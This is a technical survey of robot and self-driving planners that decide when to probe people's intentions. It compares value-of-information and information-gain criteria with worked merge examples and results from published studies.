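The method that Golovin and colleagues introduced, called EC², imagines a link between every two hypotheses that call for different actions. The weight of a link is the product of the two probabilities. A test cuts a link if its result rules out the hypothesis at either end, and the planner greedily chooses the test that should cut the most weight for its cost. In the example with 100 hypotheses, the only links are between hypothesis 100 and each of the others. Test 100 is certain to cut all of them, so the planner picks it first. The expected cost of testing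 is never more than

2 ln(1/p_min) + 1

times the lowest possible, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 100 equally likely hypotheses, that is a factor of about 10, which is a worst case and not a prediction.

EC² assumes that each hypothesis calls for only one action, but often several would do. In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) let the groups overlap and link larger sets of hypotheses that have no action in common. They prove that no links remain exactly when a single action suits every remaining hypothesis, and they give a similar guarantee on cost.

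They then compared methods on a film search. A simulated user had one of 1,682 films in mind and repeatedly said which of two films was closer to it. The program could stop when every remaining film belonged to the same group. The table shows the average number of questions.

| How the program chose questions | 8 groups, each film in 2 | 12 groups, each film in 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping decision regions | 6.7 | 5.3 |
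| EC², with each film in one group | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Eliminating as many films as possible | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| One-step EVOI | 10.3 | 8.8 |

All four programs stopped under the same condition, so the differences come from how they chose questions. Because the answers contain no noise, eliminating as many films as possible is the same as maximising information gain about the film. So information gain did better than EVOI in this experiment, because the EVOI program looked only one question ahead.

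Javdani and colleagues got a different result with a simulated robot arm pushing a button on a microwave oven. The oven's exact position was uncertain, and the arm could locate it by moving until it touched something. Over 1,000 trials, one-step EVOI did about as well as the decision-region method, and both clearly beat a method that eliminated as many candidate locations as possible. Two or three touches were usually enough, which probably explains why looking only one step ahead did so little harm. A merge also leaves time for only a few probes, so the microwave result may be the better guide to how one-step EVOI would perform there.

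Javdani's 2017 thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, describes the goal as reducing uncertainty just enough to make a decision. It criticises entropy reduction as indiscriminate and lists the 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues among its examples.

The method with overlapping groups becomes slow when many actions suit the same hypothesis. In the film search, its running time rose from 0.03 seconds with one group per film to as much as two minutes with four. A later method, DiRECt, avoids this slowdown. *Bayesian Active Edge Evaluation on Expensive Graphs* (2017) explains that DiRECt turns a problem with m overlapping groups into m problems without overlap, each of which EC² can handle.

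Noise is a harder problem for the merging car. Javdani and colleagues assume that each hypothesis fixes the result of every test, but holding drivers sometimes slow in response to a nudge. As *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) points out, a noisy result can't reduce the probability of any hypothesis to zero, so it never fully cuts a link. Golovin and colleagues treat each possible pattern of errors as a separate copy of the hypothesis, but this helps only if the complete set of tests would settle the matter.

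*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) covers cases where some chance of error remains even after every test, so the designer must set how much error is acceptable. For the merge, the payoffs already determine this limit. At p = 0.92, the car has an 8% chance of a bad merge, and the value of one more nudge exactly equals its penalty of 1.

### The case for information gain

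Information gain makes most sense when the designer doesn't know how the robot will use the information. For example, a home robot might learn a person's habits in the morning and use them for several different jobs later in the day. Its designer should average the EVOI over the decisions that might come up. If nobody knows which decisions are likely, the designer can use entropy, which already averages over every decision threshold.

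The payoffs may also be unknown when the car probes but known when it acts. Suppose a wrong merge loses 30 on a dry road and 90 on an icy one, the two conditions are equally likely, and the car will find out which it faces after the nudge. At p = 0.5 the nudge is worth 1.5 if the road is dry and nothing if it is icy, or 0.75 on average. A designer can calculate this average directly for two known possibilities, but when there are hundreds and no probabilities for them, information gain may be as good a substitute as any.

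Computation is another reason, because EVOI requires the planner to find the best action after each reaction, which in driving means making a new plan each time. Krause and Guestrin prove that computing the EVOI of a set of observations is #P-complete, even in a simple model where the observations are independent given the hidden state. #P-complete problems include counting the solutions to a logical formula, which is thought to be harder than finding one. They also show that no efficient method can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the true value, unless P = NP.

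Exact information gain can be just as hard to compute when there are many variables. But Krause and Guestrin show that a planner can estimate it by random sampling and still keep almost all of the 63% guarantee. EVOI has no comparable guarantee for greedy choices.

An information bonus can partly make up for a planner's short horizon. With a cost of 1 per nudge, a car that plans one nudge at a time should nudge only if p is above 0.47. The threshold falls to about 0.28 if the car can plan two nudges ahead, and to about 0.24 if it can plan three. A car that plans only one nudge at a time but has an information bonus of 3.5 per bit also starts nudging at about 0.24.

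At p = 0.35, this car even carries out the worthwhile two-nudge plan. The bonus for the first nudge is 1.25, more than its cost. If the driver slows, the bonus for a second nudge is 1.20, so the car nudges again. If the driver doesn't slow, the bonus for another nudge drops to 0.34 and the car gives up. If the driver slows both times, the bonus drops to 0.49 and the car merges ahead.

This is partly luck, because the weight of 3.5 suits these payoffs and this cost. A designer would have to work out the value of the longer plans to know that. The same car still skips worthwhile nudges when p is high.

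## Planners that let the driving task decide how much to probe

A planner that calculates the value of longer plans directly doesn't need an information bonus or its weight λ. It starts from the last decision and works backwards.

Let x be the physical state, such as the positions and speeds of the cars, and b the belief about the driver. The highest expected payoff from step k onwards is

V_k(x, b) = max_u { r(x, u) + E[V_k+1(x′, b′)] }.

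Here u is the car's action, r is the payoff at this step, and x′ and b′ are the physical state and belief after the driver reacts. The expectation averages over the kinds of driver, weighted by b, and over their possible reactions. The equation is the Bellman recursion. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, write it for a robot that minimises a penalty instead of maximising a payoff, so the only difference is that the maximum becomes a minimum.

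In the merge, the last decision is between merging ahead and merging behind, so V is the larger of 40p − 30 and 0. One step earlier, the car can also nudge, for a penalty of 1. At p = 0.5, nudging is worth

−1 + 0.55 × 2.73 + 0.45 × 0 ≈ 0.5,

which is more than the 0 for merging behind, so the car nudges. At p = 0.2, nudging is worth −1, because V is 0 at both of the beliefs it can lead to. The nudge would still remove 0.25 bits of uncertainty, but entropy doesn't appear in the recursion, so the car gets no credit for that. If the planner starts two steps before the last decision, the same calculation also finds the worthwhile pair of nudges at p = 0.35.

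The value of nudging also depends on the physical state. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the gap closes while the car is nudging, whichever kind of driver it faces. If the gap closes, the car has to merge behind, so nudging at p = 0.5 is worth −1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.05. If the chance is above one third, the car shouldn't nudge. An information bonus would be the same whatever the chance, because the car learns just as much about the driver when the gap closes.

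Kaelbling and colleagues describe optimal behavior in a POMDP as "something akin to a 'value of information' calculation, only more complex". As with any planner, the designer still has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one hard brake.

### When learning leaves the future cost unchanged

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, isolate the value of learning in about the simplest system that has any. A controller chooses an input u and observes θu plus random noise, where θ is an unknown constant. Its belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean m and variance P. If the noise has a variance of 1, each observation reduces P to

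P / (1 + Pu²).

A larger input therefore reveals more. If P starts at 1, an input of 1 halves the variance, an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth, and an input of 0 reveals nothing.

These planners split the expected future cost into two parts: the cost if the controller learned nothing from the current input, and the change in cost due to the fall in the variance of its estimate of θ. When the second part is zero for every input, the controller can do no better than treat its estimate of θ as the true value, which engineers call certainty equivalence.

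In one of their examples, the future cost is P − γ when the variance P is above some level γ, and zero otherwise. Reducing the variance lowers this cost until P reaches γ. After that, the controller can keep learning about θ, but without lowering the cost further.

They also prove that, for smooth cost functions, learning has no effect at any belief if and only if the EVPI is zero everywhere, meaning that the expected future cost equals the average of what it would be if θ were known.

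Their results also show a risk for planners that only estimate the future cost. If a planner uses m² + P/2 as its estimate, any action that reduces the variance raises the expected future cost, so the planner will avoid learning. This couldn't happen with the true optimal cost, because the controller could ignore what it had learned. A planner without an information bonus therefore needs a good estimate of the future cost to decide well when to probe.

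### Dual control

*Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced dual control, in which a controller chooses actions both to serve the task and to affect what it will learn. *Dual control theory. II*, published two months later, derived the optimal algorithm in general form.

Engineers say an action has a dual effect if it can change the controller's uncertainty about the hidden state, even if the change isn't useful. For example, the nudge at p = 0.2 has a dual effect, although it can't help the car.

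Dual control is explicit if the designer adds a reward for learning, as Sadigh and colleagues did in 2016. It is implicit if learning counts only through its effect on later costs, as in the Bellman recursion. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments*, a 2025 paper on robot navigation, criticises an explicit planner because it always tries to reduce uncertainty, even where that doesn't affect performance. (The same paper takes its own approach from an implicit planner for highway merges.)

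Implicit planners have to approximate because solving the recursion exactly takes too much computation. If a car has three possible actions and a driver has two possible reactions, there are about 60 million sequences of ten actions and reactions, which cover only two seconds of driving at five decisions a second. Much of the difficulty comes from the hidden state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that a planner that can see the whole state can find the best policy in polynomial time, whereas planning with a partly hidden state (a POMDP) is PSPACE-complete.

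Even the system with one unknown constant generally has no formula for its optimal cost. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) prove that an optimal policy exists for a version with several unknown constants and an endless series of decisions, and that standard iterative methods converge to the optimal cost. To get this result, they replace the normally distributed noise with noise that takes countably many values, and they leave open how close the two problems are.

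### A tree of possible reactions

Hu and Fisac made the recursion manageable for driving by using MPC over a scenario tree. The root is the present. Each branch represents one way the driver might react, and each node holds a predicted physical state, a predicted belief and an action for the car. The planner chooses all the actions together to minimize the expected cost over the whole tree.

A tree for the merge would have a nudge at the root and two branches, one where the driver slows and one where the driver doesn't. The planner updates p to 0.82 on the first branch and 0.11 on the second, and it can choose a different merge on each. The nudge has value only if the planner can do both. If the car had to make the same merge on both branches, its best option would be to merge behind, with a payoff of 0, so the nudge would be worth nothing. If it could choose separately but p stayed at 0.5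 on both branches, merging ahead would have an expected payoff of −10 on each, so the car would merge behind either way and the nudge would again be worth nothing.

Real driving has continuous positions and speeds, so Hu and Fisac needed several shortcuts. They approximate the driver's noisy choices with a normal distribution centered on the best action for that driver, which lets the planner update its belief with a formula. They draw a few random samples in advance, then shift and stretch them to fit the predicted belief at each node. When the planner changes the car's actions, the predicted reactions and their probabilities change too, so the planner can find actions that make different kinds of driver behave differently.

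The tree branches only for the first few steps, because each extra one multiplies the number of nodes. In the remaining steps, which Hu and Fisac call exploitation steps, each branch continues as a single path and the planner stops updating its belief from the driver's reactions. The car can still act differently on each branch, so the planner accounts for the benefit of what the car learns during the branching steps, but not of anything it could learn later.

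The resulting policy provably has a dual effect, but this is a weak guarantee because any action that can change the uncertainty has one. The evidence that the planner probes for good reasons has to come from the simulations.

### The 2022 comparison

In the first test, a car tried to overtake a human driver who might be attentive or distracted and might prefer either lane. The second took place at an intersection, where the driver might be more or less cooperative and might have different expectations of how the car would behave. Hu and Fisac varied each planner's penalty for coming close to the other vehicle and its limits on acceleration, and ran each design with 100 random seeds.

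They compared the implicit planner with an explicit one that used the information gain from the 2018 work by Sadigh and colleagues, with a λ they had tuned. The explicit planner also kept collisions low, but its driving cost was consistently higher. In one run, it reduced its uncertainty quickly but missed a more efficient pass on the right. The planners that did not probe all crashed in that run. In another run, the driver would have made room, but a planner that only learned passively stayed behind for the full 10 seconds of the simulation. The implicit planner overtook in 6 seconds.

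The explicit dual planner took 0.481 seconds to compute each step, and the implicit one took 0.478. With three people in the scene, the times rose to 4.17 and 4.03 seconds. The car was supposed to make a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so neither planner was fast enough on that computer.

The similar times suggest that the explicit planner used the same kind of tree with an information bonus added. If so, it double-counted the benefit of learning, once through better later actions and again through the bonus. The comparison would then show that a bonus harms a planner that already values information correctly, but not how well a bonus works in a simpler planner that needs one.

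### Five planners and a switch

The December 2025 study by Qi and colleagues tests a bonus in a simpler planner. It compares five kinds of MPC in the ramp merge with cautious and aggressive drivers:

- The robust planner prepares for the worst the other driver could do.
- The non-reactive planner considers several futures, but in all of them the driver roughly keeps the present acceleration.
- The reactive planner models how each kind of driver would respond to the car, but doesn't update its belief.
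- The explicit dual planner adds an information bonus to the reactive one.
- The implicit dual planner updates the belief inside the tree and has no bonus.

The table shows averages over 600 runs. Driving cost combines control effort with departures from the desired motion.

| Planner | Merged ahead | Time to finish | Control effort | Driving cost | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
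| Robust | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 105.3 | 578.8 | 0.047 s |
| Non-reactive | 4.6% | 5.22 s | 54.1 | 314.8 | 0.324 s |
| Reactive | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 16.2 | 109.7 | 0.431 s |
| Explicit dual | 47.3% | 4.62 s | 22.9 | 80.6 | 0.434 s |
| Implicit dual | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 12.6 | 68.9 | 1.148 s |
| Switching | 44.8% | 4.67 s | 14.5 | 72.3 | 0.313 s |

The explicit planner merged ahead slightly more often than the implicit one, but it used almost twice the control effort and had a 17% higher driving cost. With 600 runs each, that difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance. Qi and colleagues explain that the explicit planner may probe when it doesn't need to.

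The bonus still achieved most of the reduction in driving cost, which fell by 29 from the reactive planner to the explicit one and by only another 12 from there to the implicit one. The bonus rewards the car for being close to the other vehicle, in proportion to the probability of "cautious" times the probability of "aggressive", a product that is highest when the car is least sure. Because the planner doesn't have to predict how its belief will change, the bonus adds only 0.003 seconds of computation, compared with about 0.7 seconds for updating the belief throughout the tree.

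The explicit planner might have done better with a different weight. Qi and colleagues tuned each planner's specific settings so that all five behaved similarly when there was no interaction, which may not have produced the best weight for a merge.

They then trained a neural network to choose among the robust, reactive and implicit dual planners at each step, based on the motion of both vehicles and the current belief. The training data came from more than 10,000 simulated traffic scenes, each labelled with the simplest planner whose result was close to the best. Training penalised the network more for choosing a planner that was too simple than for choosing one that was too complex.

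The switching planner used the implicit dual planner in only 1.4% of steps, the reactive planner in 42.3% and the robust planner in 56.3%. Its driving cost was 5% higher than the implicit planner's, but it took about a quarter of the computing time. At an intersection without signals, it crossed first in 46.2% of runs, compared with 48.5% for the implicit planner and 23.9% for the reactive one.

So planning a probe was rarely worthwhile, even in scenes that Qi and colleagues had chosen because the two cars were likely to interact. The switching planner is still too slow, despite its low average computing time, because the simulated car makes a new decision every 0.05 seconds and the implicit planner needs more than a second when the car has to probe.

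### Several lanes and several drivers

Most implicit planners have dealt with one other driver in one lane. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, September 2026) extends the method to several drivers and several lanes. At every node of the tree, the planner decides whether to change lanes and whether to be in front of, behind, or to one side of each nearby vehicle. These choices are represented by integers, while steering and acceleration are continuous, so the planner solves a mixed-integer program. The cost function covers speed, lane position, effort and safety violations, and includes no reward for information.

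The car probed anyway, in three settings. On a ramp, it accelerated after 0.8 seconds, saw the other driver yield and merged ahead. On a three-lane highway with 8 to 20 slower vehicles, it moved slightly towards the next lane, and a driver there sped up to close the gap. The car's belief about that driver settled on "aggressive", so it stayed in its lane until the driver had passed and then changed lanes. In a roundabout, it tested whether a driver in the outer lane would let it out. It left if the driver yielded, and otherwise drove another lap.

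A single highway problem can have 819 whole-number variables. To save time, Zhu and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which represents the problem's variables and constraints as linked points, to predict the best values for these variables. The planner fixes every variable whose value the network predicts with at least 95% confidence and solves for the rest. In 411 test problems, this fixed 76.3% of the variables, 99.95% of them correctly. Solving became 2.5 times faster on average, and the value of the plan's cost function never rose by more than 0.008%. Solving still took about 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, which was too slow because the car needed an answer every 0.2 seconds.

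These demonstrations show that probing can emerge from the driving cost in complicated traffic. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their planner with one that uses an information bonus or one that doesn't probe, so they don't show how much the probing helped.

The tree is also very sparse. It has 31 nodes over eight steps and branches only in the first two, with two reactions at each branching step, so it covers four futures in all. Five nearby drivers who may each be cautious or aggressive make 32 combinations. The planner redraws its samples as it goes, but at any one step it may leave out the combination the car most needs to prepare for.

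### Drivers who react at once

All of these results come from simulations, and the simulated drivers resemble the planner's model of them. In the studies by Qi and Zhu, the planner has the exact rule the other drivers follow and lacks only the value that makes each one cautious or aggressive. Hu and Fisac simulated their drivers with the same game-theoretic method their planner used to predict them. An implicit planner uses this model both to interpret a reaction and to calculate what the reaction will be worth, so a wrong model can make it probe too much or too little.

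The simulated drivers respond to the car within a single time step, which is a particular concern because people often take around a second to respond to another car. The tree branches for only two steps, which is 0.1 seconds for Qi and colleagues and 0.4 seconds on the highway for Zhu and colleagues. If the simulated drivers took a second to respond, both kinds would behave identically while the tree was branching. The planner would then predict that a nudge would reveal nothing, and would probably not make one.

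A designer could make the tree branch for longer, but covering one second on the highway would take five branching steps and increase the tree from 31 nodes to 159. Another option is to use longer time steps in the branching part. An information bonus avoids some of this difficulty because it can reward the car for getting close to an uncertain driver without predicting when the driver will respond.

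### A bonus that fades

In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang and colleagues keep the bonus but reduce it as the car learns. They penalise the residual ambiguity, ρ = variance / (1 + variance).

The proof that this limits how much the car gives up in order to learn is short. Let J(U) be the cost of plan U without the penalty, and Ψ(U) the average ambiguity that the planner predicts for it. Let U⁰ be the plan with the lowest J, and U* the plan that the car actually chooses, which minimises J + λΨ to within a solver error of ε. Then

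J(U*) + λΨ(U*) ≤ J(U⁰) + λΨ(U⁰) + ε,

and therefore

J(U*) − J(U⁰) ≤ λ[Ψ(U⁰) − Ψ(U*)] + ε ≤ λρ + ε.

The last step assumes that the driver's character doesn't change, so the ambiguity can't rise above its present value of ρ. With λ = 5, the car gives up at most 2.5 when the variance is 1 and at most about 0.45 when the variance is 0.1, plus any solver error.

The bound limits how much probing can reduce driving performance, but it doesn't guarantee that probing helps. A second theorem bounds the gap between this planner and one that knows the driver's character. If the average ambiguity and solver error shrink towards zero over a long interaction, so does the average gap. A merge lasts about six seconds, so the theorem guarantees little about any single merge.

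Wang and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each of five planners in each of two scenarios, for a total of 5,000. Two of the planners they compared with their own use implicit dual control. One is their version of Hu and Fisac's planner, and the other is D-MPPI, which samples many possible control sequences and favors those with better scores. A third comparison planner is the explicit one from Sadigh and colleagues' 2018 work.

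| Planner | Merges completed | Crashes in 500 merges | Intersections crossed | Information gained per merge | Computing time in merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fading bonus | 94.6% | 6 | 93.2% | 0.58 nats | 0.32 s |
| D-MPPI (implicit) | 92.6% | 7 | 91.6% | 0.19 nats | 0.08 s |
| Hu and Fisac's method (implicit) | 91.4% | 8 | 90.4% | 0.12 nats | 0.82 s |
| 2018 method (explicit) | 86.6% | 15 | 84.4% | 0.19 nats | 1.24 s |

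The fading bonus came first in both scenarios, but its lead over the implicit planners is small. A difference of one or two crashes in 500 merges could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference in completed merges between it and D-MPPI. D-MPPI also finished merges faster (5.5 seconds against 6.0) and was the only planner here to compute a merge step within the 0.1 seconds available. It ran with the settings from its original paper, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned the other competing planners for this test.

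Success depended only loosely on how much the car learned. The fading-bonus planner gained almost five times as much information per merge as Hu and Fisac's method, and its completion rate was 3 percentage points higher. Hu and Fisac's method gained less information than the 2018 method, but its completion rate was 5 points higher. One would expect this if much of the information had no effect on how the car should drive, but the planners also differ in other ways. Only the fading-bonus planner relaxes its safety margin as it learns, and in tests of reduced versions of the planner, this accounted for much of its success.

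That margin also gives the planner a second reason to learn. The planner predicts how narrow its belief will become and how far it can then relax the margin, so J already includes some of the benefit of information, which makes the planner partly implicit. But it doesn't predict which way its belief will move, and it chooses a single sequence of actions instead of a tree. It therefore can't represent the plan "merge ahead if the driver slows, and otherwise merge behind", which provides all of the nudge's value in the merge. The car can still react when it plans again, but the planner doesn't count this benefit in advance.

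### Sure about the driver or sure about the merge

A planner with a fading bonus and one that follows the Bellman recursion can stop probing at very different times. The first stops when little uncertainty about the driver remains, while the second stops when the chance that any probe would improve its choice is too small to justify the penalty.

Suppose the traffic in front has stopped, leaving no room ahead of the driver, so the car has to merge behind, whatever the driver is like. At p = 0.5, the ambiguity is still at its maximum for two kinds of driver. A nudge would reduce it from 0.20 to an average of 0.11. With λ = 20, the car would receive a bonus of about 1.8 for this reduction, which exceeds the nudge's penalty of 1, so it would nudge. The recursion instead gives the nudge a value of −1, because the car has to make the same merge after either reaction.

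When there is room ahead and p is 0.9, the car is fairly sure of the driver, so a nudge reduces the ambiguity only from 0.08 to 0.05. The bonus is about 0.6, so the car merges ahead without nudging. Yet the nudge has an EVOI of 1.5, the same as at p = 0.5 with room ahead, and would leave the car 0.5 better off after the penalty. To make the car nudge at p = 0.9, the designer would have to raise λ to about 34, and the car would then accept a penalty of up to 3 for the useless nudge in stopped traffic.

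## Evidence from robots that ask or help people

A robot that can talk to people can probe their intent by asking a question. The main drawback is usually that answering takes the person's time, whereas a nudge from a car closes a gap in traffic. The two criteria are therefore easier to compare in robots that ask than in cars that nudge.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) sets out the costs for a robot that has just failed at a task. The robot has a diagnosis that is right with probability p, and it can either make the matching repair or first ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10, and the correct repair must still follow, so acting without asking costs 11 − 10p on average. A question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%, so asking first costs 6 − 1.5p on average.

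At p = 0.4 the robot should ask, because asking costs 5.4 and acting costs 7. At p = 0.8 it should act, because acting costs 3 and asking costs 4.8. Before subtracting the question's cost of 3, the EVOI of the answer is 4.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The robot should stop asking once p reaches 0.59. That threshold would be 0.82 if a question cost 1 and 0.24 if it cost 6. If a question cost 10, the robot should never ask.

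By this formula, even a free question does harm when p is above 0.94. The theorem about free information assumes that the robot can ignore what it hears, but the robot in this formula follows every definite answer, including wrong ones.

A robot can choose questions by information gain without knowing any of these costs. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) describes a robot that is told "bring me a book" when several books are in view. It treats every candidate as equally likely, asks about the visual attribute with the highest information gain, and repeats this until one object is left. It would keep asking even if the person would be happy with any of the remaining books.

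### Expected Myopic Gain

In 2010, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, applied EVOI to a robot whose human operator is too busy to supervise it all the time. The robot is unsure how its world works or what the operator wants. It has a policy, which gives an action for every state, and it can ask the operator for a missing fact. The gain from asking question q and hearing answer o is

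gain(q, o) = V(new policy | new belief) − V(old policy | new belief),

where V is the expected total reward from the robot's current state onwards. This is Raiffa and Schlaifer's value of a single result, and Expected Myopic Gain is its average over the possible answers. The robot asks the question with the highest expected gain minus cost, if that is above zero.

The method is myopic because it plans only one question ahead, although it counts the answer's effect on all later rewards. Cohn and colleagues show that it is optimal when the robot can ask exactly one question, in its current state, and after the answer commits to a policy that it never revises. This is because a robot that will learn nothing more can do no better than follow the best policy under its new belief.

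The method was tested in a grid of nine squares with a goal worth 1 and two hazards worth −10 and −2. The robot didn't know where its moves would take it, but it could ask for the true probabilities of one move from one square. The table shows how much the answer improved the robot's reward, averaged over ten batches of 10,000 randomly drawn worlds.

| How the question was chosen | Average improvement in reward |
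| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.382 |
| Expected Myopic Gain | 0.715 |
| Best fixed question, picked with hindsight | 0.740 |
| Best question for each world, picked with hindsight | 3.12 |

Under Expected Myopic Gain, the robot asks about a move from the square on the way to the goal where a wrong step loses the most reward. Four moves are possible there, all equally worth asking about in advance. The best fixed question does 0.025 better only because it happened to matter most in that batch, so the gap is not a fault in the method. The figures are in units of reward, so they also show the most reward the robot should give up to ask each question.

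Cohn and colleagues then violated the two conditions. In a smaller world, the robot unexpectedly learned one or two more facts after its question, without having to ask for them. The value of the question fell from 0.020 to 0.016 with one extra fact and to 0.012 with two, but the method still estimated it at 0.021. With a penalty of 0.015 per question, the robot would therefore have asked when it should have waited for the two extra facts.

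Waiting can also make a question more useful. In the grid, a rule that postponed the question until some answer would change the robot's next move raised the improvement from 0.715, for asking at the start, to 0.869, because by then the robot knew which hazard it was near. Asking at a random moment did slightly better than asking at the start (0.750). The rule made no difference when the robot asked about the rewards in each square, because those answers helped it decide where to head from the beginning.

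### The 2011 comparison

The 2010 study did not compare its approach with a method that chose questions by uncertainty. Cohn, Durfee and Singh included such a method a year later in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*. Their robot knows how the world works but not what the operator values. It can ask what the operator would do in any situation, including ones it may never reach.

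The rival method, Active Sampling, comes from a 2009 paper by Lopes, Melo and Montesano. The robot asks about the situation where it is least sure what the operator would do, as measured by entropy. This criterion is closely related to information gain, because when answers contain no noise, the least predictable answer is also the most informative. Cohn and colleagues scored both methods by policy loss, the reward the robot gives up by following its own policy instead of the operator's, so their scores measure task performance rather than the accuracy of the robot's belief.

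The first test took place in a grid of 441 squares with two regions that could each be a goal or a puddle, for 2,500 possible reward functions in all. The researchers varied the discount factor, which sets how much of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay. Expected Myopic Gain chose the better first question at every setting, but the results for up to five questions were more mixed:

- At 0.2, only rewards near the start matter. Expected Myopic Gain was clearly better throughout, and Active Sampling did about as well as random questions.
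- At 0.9, the setting that Lopes and colleagues had used, Expected Myopic Gain was ahead for the second to fourth questions.
- At 0.99, Active Sampling was ahead after four and five questions.
- At 0.999, Expected Myopic Gain was ahead again. Nearly all the reward now came from the place where the robot settled, and its questions mapped the area around the goal.

EVOI helped most when much of the uncertainty clearly did not affect the reward. When most of the uncertainty did affect it, the drawback of choosing questions one at a time cancelled EVOI's advantage.

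The second test used a simulated highway with 1,000 possible sets of driving preferences. There were too many situations to consider them all, so each method scored randomly drawn questions until its time ran out. Active Sampling scored a question about 200 times faster, because Expected Myopic Gain has to work out a new policy for every possible answer. Active Sampling found the better question when the time limit was under three seconds, but Expected Myopic Gain did at three seconds or more. Extra time didn't improve Active Sampling's results.

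A hybrid of Active Sampling and Expected Myopic Gain did at least as well as either method alone at every time limit. It used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions, then applied Expected Myopic Gain to the top ones for as long as time allowed. Cohn and colleagues also tested a series of questions with about two seconds to choose each. In that time, Active Sampling could compare 400 questions and Expected Myopic Gain only two. Active Sampling did better than Expected Myopic Gain, but the hybrid did better than both by shortlisting two questions from 16. Expected Myopic Gain overtook the hybrid only when it had twice as long, and then only from the third question onwards.

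Faster computers have since shortened all of these times, but replanning for every answer is still necessary. The hybrid therefore remains a sensible design for a robot that must decide quickly. Both tests used computer programs as operators, so they did not measure which questions people find easy to answer.

### Questions that people can answer

Information gain has a better record in preference learning, where a robot shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which is better. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compared it with volume removal, a popular criterion at the time. Volume removal scores a question by

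1 − Σ (average probability of each answer)²,

where the average is over the possible users. With two options the highest score is 0.5, which a question gets whenever the robot thinks both answers are equally likely, for whatever reason. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same motion twice achieves this score, although the answer reveals nothing. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for a question usually stopped before it found this one. It could still produce questions such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

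Information gain avoids this because it can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | the person's preferences).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is how unsure the person would be when answering. For two identical motions, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain, their difference, is 0. If half the possible users would certainly choose one motion and half the other, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most a two-answer question can provide. Volume removal gives both questions 0.5. For the nudge at p = 0.5, the terms are 0.99 and 0.60, and the gain is 0.40.

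The researchers tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions. That preference measures the final result, whereas the study's tests with simulated users mostly showed that the robot's estimate of the preferences became accurate sooner.

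Bıyık and colleagues did not test EVOI, so none of this is evidence against it. EVOI would also give two identical motions a score of zero if it used the same model of how people answer.

They also derive a stopping rule. The robot subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and stops asking when even the best question scores below zero. This rule is provably optimal if the goal is to maximize information gain minus cost, but the cost has to be expressed in bits. They set the cost by simulating 100 users and finding where further questions stopped improving the estimate.

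### Choosing the question and the moment together

Two of the same researchers later used EVOI for a robot that asks while it works. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, describe a robot that has learned in advance how good each action is for each of many possible tasks. It doesn't know which task the person has in mind. At every step it considers pairs of actions, estimates the EVOI of asking which one the person prefers, and asks the best of these questions if its EVOI is above a threshold c. One calculation therefore settles both what to ask and when. (The printed formula picks the best action separately for each task before averaging, which would make every question worth zero. The text describes the improvement in the one action that the robot takes.)

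To save computation, the robot values each action as if it will know the task from the next step on. This shortcut eliminates probing in a POMDP planner, but here it usefully ensures that a question can have value only if the answer might change what the robot is about to do. The effect is similar to that of the 2010 postponement rule. The method also assumes that the robot will ask no further questions. Myers and colleagues suggest that the two errors partly cancel, since assuming it will know the task makes the robot too optimistic about its future, while assuming it will ask nothing more makes it too pessimistic.

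Twenty-two people then answered questions from a simulated car on a crowded highway.

| Measure | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Departure from the person's preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Departure from the preferred speed is a measure of task payoff, and the EVOI car stayed much closer to that speed while asking fewer questions. But the uncertainty method is a weak baseline. It asks whenever the value of its best action is uncertain, then offers the two actions that look best on average, whether or not the answer would reduce that uncertainty. Most of its questions were repeats. A method that chose questions by information gain would at least have favored ones with informative answers.

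In a set of grid worlds, the same uncertainty method did worse than asking at random. The robot was very unsure where the goal was but expected roughly the same total reward wherever the goal was, so the variance of that reward was a poor guide to when to ask.

Myers and colleagues chose c to get the number of questions they wanted. Because c is in units of reward, a designer could instead set it to the reward lost by interrupting the person.

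### A robot that asks while cooking

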